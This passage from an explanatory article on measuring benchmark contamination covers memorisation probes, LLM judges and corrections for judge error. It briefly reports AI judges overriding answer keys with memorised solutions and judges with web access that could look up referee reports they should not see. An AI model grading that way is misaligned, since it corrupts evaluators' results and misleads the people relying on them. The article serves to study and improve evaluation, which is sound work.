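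The best models reconstructed a quarter of the exam questions, but this doesn't show that they had memorised them, because someone who knows medicine can often guess a question from its answer choices. If the choices are four types of anaemia, for example, the question is probably about a patient with anaemia. Nananukul and Kejriwal therefore had two runs of Claude Opus 5.5 inspect 120 successful reconstructions. Both runs judged 107 of them inferable from the choices and textbook knowledge, and neither found a distinctive detail of the original question in any reconstruction. This is limited evidence against memorisation, because the models being tested had been told not to invent patient details.

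The study also gave each model the first half of 180 questions and asked for the rest. A model that has memorised a question should complete it more accurately when told which dataset it came from, but the overlap with the true text was 22.4 with the dataset's name and 22.3 without it, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. The test therefore found no sign that the models had memorised the questions word for word, but it doesn't rule out that they had memorised the answers.

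Models answered 88.4% of the questions that they could reconstruct correctly, compared with 81.0% of the others. Question difficulty could explain this gap, because some questions are easier both to answer and to reconstruct by guessing. When the researchers compared models on the same question, those that could reconstruct it were no longer clearly more likely to answer it correctly.

The study also removed the answer choices and had the judge grade free-text answers. Average accuracy fell from 82.3% to 50.9%. Some of this drop is because models can no longer recognise the right choice, but some questions also have several right answers once the choices are gone. For example, one question asks for a tool used in gene editing, and the answer in the key is CRISPR. A candidate that named another such tool would be right but wouldn't match the key.

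A veterinarian reviewed 50 of the judge's verdicts on these free-text answers, half of them acceptances and half rejections. The veterinarian agreed with 49 and called the other one borderline. This result is encouraging for grading short medical answers, but the veterinarian saw the judge's verdict and reason before rating each one, which may have increased agreement. Even without that effect, 25 correct rejections are too few to rule out an error rate above 10%. The veterinarian did not review verdicts on the reconstructed questions. On those, the judge accepted 119 of 120 full paraphrases and rejected all 156 deliberate mismatches, but it missed about 16% of the true matches in a harder test with short questions and near misses.

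Reddy and Karmakar used a similar probe on MMLU. They hid either a wrong answer choice or a word in the question, and flagged the question as memorised if the model reproduced the exact word or at least half of the choice. By that rule, models had memorised 72.5% of the questions on average. This is far too high as an estimate of memory, because a competent reader can often guess a missing word from context. The results for DeepSeek-R1 are especially doubtful because it partly matched 76.6% of the hidden choices but never reproduced a choice or a word exactly. That would also happen if the program had compared a long response with a short expected answer.

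Asking the candidate to recite a benchmark question gives strong evidence of memory only if it reproduces something it couldn't have inferred, such as an unusual name or a misprint. A candidate that can't recite the question may still remember the solution, so failure is only weak evidence that the problem is new to it.

### The judge may remember the problem too

Contamination can also affect the judge. If the original problem appeared many times in the judge's training data, it may grade a variant against the memorized solution. In the experiments with false answer keys, some judges overrode the reference in this way. Lee and colleagues found that judges ignored the key more often when the false answer was a famous person than when it was an obscure one. Judges might also ignore the key on famous mathematics problems, which are the ones evaluators tend to alter.

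GPT-5 followed the altered answer keys almost perfectly, so newer judges may rely less on memory. However, *Task Matters* (2025) found the same reliance on memory in GPT-4o's verdicts and warns that stronger models might be worse, though its evidence about GPT-5.2 comes from answering questions, not grading. Neither study tested variants of proofs, so an evaluator has to measure the effect on the problems in their own benchmark.

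A judge with internet access can also look up material it shouldn't see. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) tested judges on proofs from First Proof, whose referee reports are public. The researchers blocked First Proof's website and GitHub, then checked which sites the judges had visited. They also added a separate step to check whether the proof addresses the assigned problem. This step would be useful for variants, where a candidate may give a correct proof of the original problem instead.

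### What the judge's errors do to the comparison

Suppose a judge passes 80% of a candidate's solutions to original problems and 60% of its solutions to variants. On the originals, the judge accepts 90% of the sound solutions and 20% of the unsound ones. Correcting for these errors gives a true share of sound solutions of (0.80 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or about 86%. If the error rates are the same for the variants, their true share is (0.60 − 0.20)/(0.90 − 0.20), or about 57%. The true gap is then about 29 points, larger than the 20-point gap in the judge's pass rates.

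But the judge's error rates may be different on variants. A judge that has memorized the original's solution may accept a copy of it as a solution to the variant. If this raises its false acceptance rate on variants to 40%, the true rate is (0.60 − 0.40)/(0.90 − 0.40) = 40%. The judge may also reject sound solutions because their answers differ from the memorized one. If it accepts 70% of the sound variant solutions and still accepts 20% of the unsound ones, the true rate is (0.60 − 0.20)/(0.70 − 0.20) = 80%.

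| The judge's errors on variants | Originals | Variants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not corrected | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| Same as on originals | 86% | 57% | 29 points |
| Accepts 40% of unsound solutions | 86% | 40% | 46 points |
| Accepts only 70% of sound solutions | 86% | 80% | 6 points |

The same verdicts could mean that the candidate fails on more than half of the variants, or that it handles them almost as well as the originals. To interpret them, an evaluator needs variants of similar difficulty that also meet these conditions:

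1. **The candidate hasn't seen the variants.** A published variant can enter the next model's training data, so the evaluator should write new ones for each round or keep them private.
2. **The judge has a reference solution for each variant.** Without one, it may compare the work with the original solution it remembers. A person should check the reference, because a model that writes it could make the same mistake as the candidate.
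3. **Experts measure the judge's errors separately on originals and variants.** To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between false acceptance rates of 20% and 40%, they need to grade about 80 unsound solutions of each kind.
4. **The marking scheme rewards the step that the change affects.** Suppose a candidate claims that n³ + 5n equals (n − 1)n(n + 1) and then correctly proves that 6 divides this product. With the seven-point scheme for n³ − n, it would lose only the point for factoring and get 6. A scheme for the variant could give 3 points for dealing correctly with the extra 6n, and cap any proof that relies on the false equation at 2.

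If a large gap remains after the correction, and a solver that can't have seen the originals shows no such gap, recall is the most likely explanation for much of the candidate's advantage on the originals. The gap is measured over the whole set of problems, so it doesn't show which individual solutions the candidate remembered.

### Recall as a part of reasoning

One objection to all these designs is that reasoning and recall aren't mutually exclusive. Mathematicians remember hundreds of lemmas, and a proof is no worse for using a remembered fact, such as that a square is never negative. Nwadike and colleagues agree that the two overlap, and describe the looser pattern-matching they call comprehension as a base on which reasoning builds.

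Reasoning often uses recalled lemmas, and these tests allow that. A candidate that knows the product of three consecutive integers is divisible by 6 can use that fact to prove the same of n³ + 5n, as long as it notices that the expression equals (n − 1)n(n + 1) + 6n. The variant catches only a candidate that recalls the whole argument and fails to adapt it. Similarly, the First Proof system that used a known but tedious strategy still had to make it work on a problem with no published solution. Applying known methods to new problems is a large part of what people want from a research assistant, whether or not they call it reasoning.

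An evaluator can also choose problems that need more than a remembered formula. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2026) includes instructions for GPT-4o to rate mathematics problems from 0 to 1. A problem gets 0 if a single standard formula gives the answer, and 1 if it needs something like an unusual construction or at least four linked deductions. These ratings don't measure what a particular candidate remembers. A model may know an ingenious construction from a famous proof as well as it knows the quadratic formula, so the ratings are most useful for problems that are also new.

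It helps to report exactly what the candidate could have remembered. For example, an evaluator could report that the candidate solved 57% of variants whose solutions it had not seen, compared with 86% of the published originals. Another evaluator can check that result, but not the claim that the candidate "reasons 57% of the time", because the candidate may have combined remembered lemmas with new steps in every solution.
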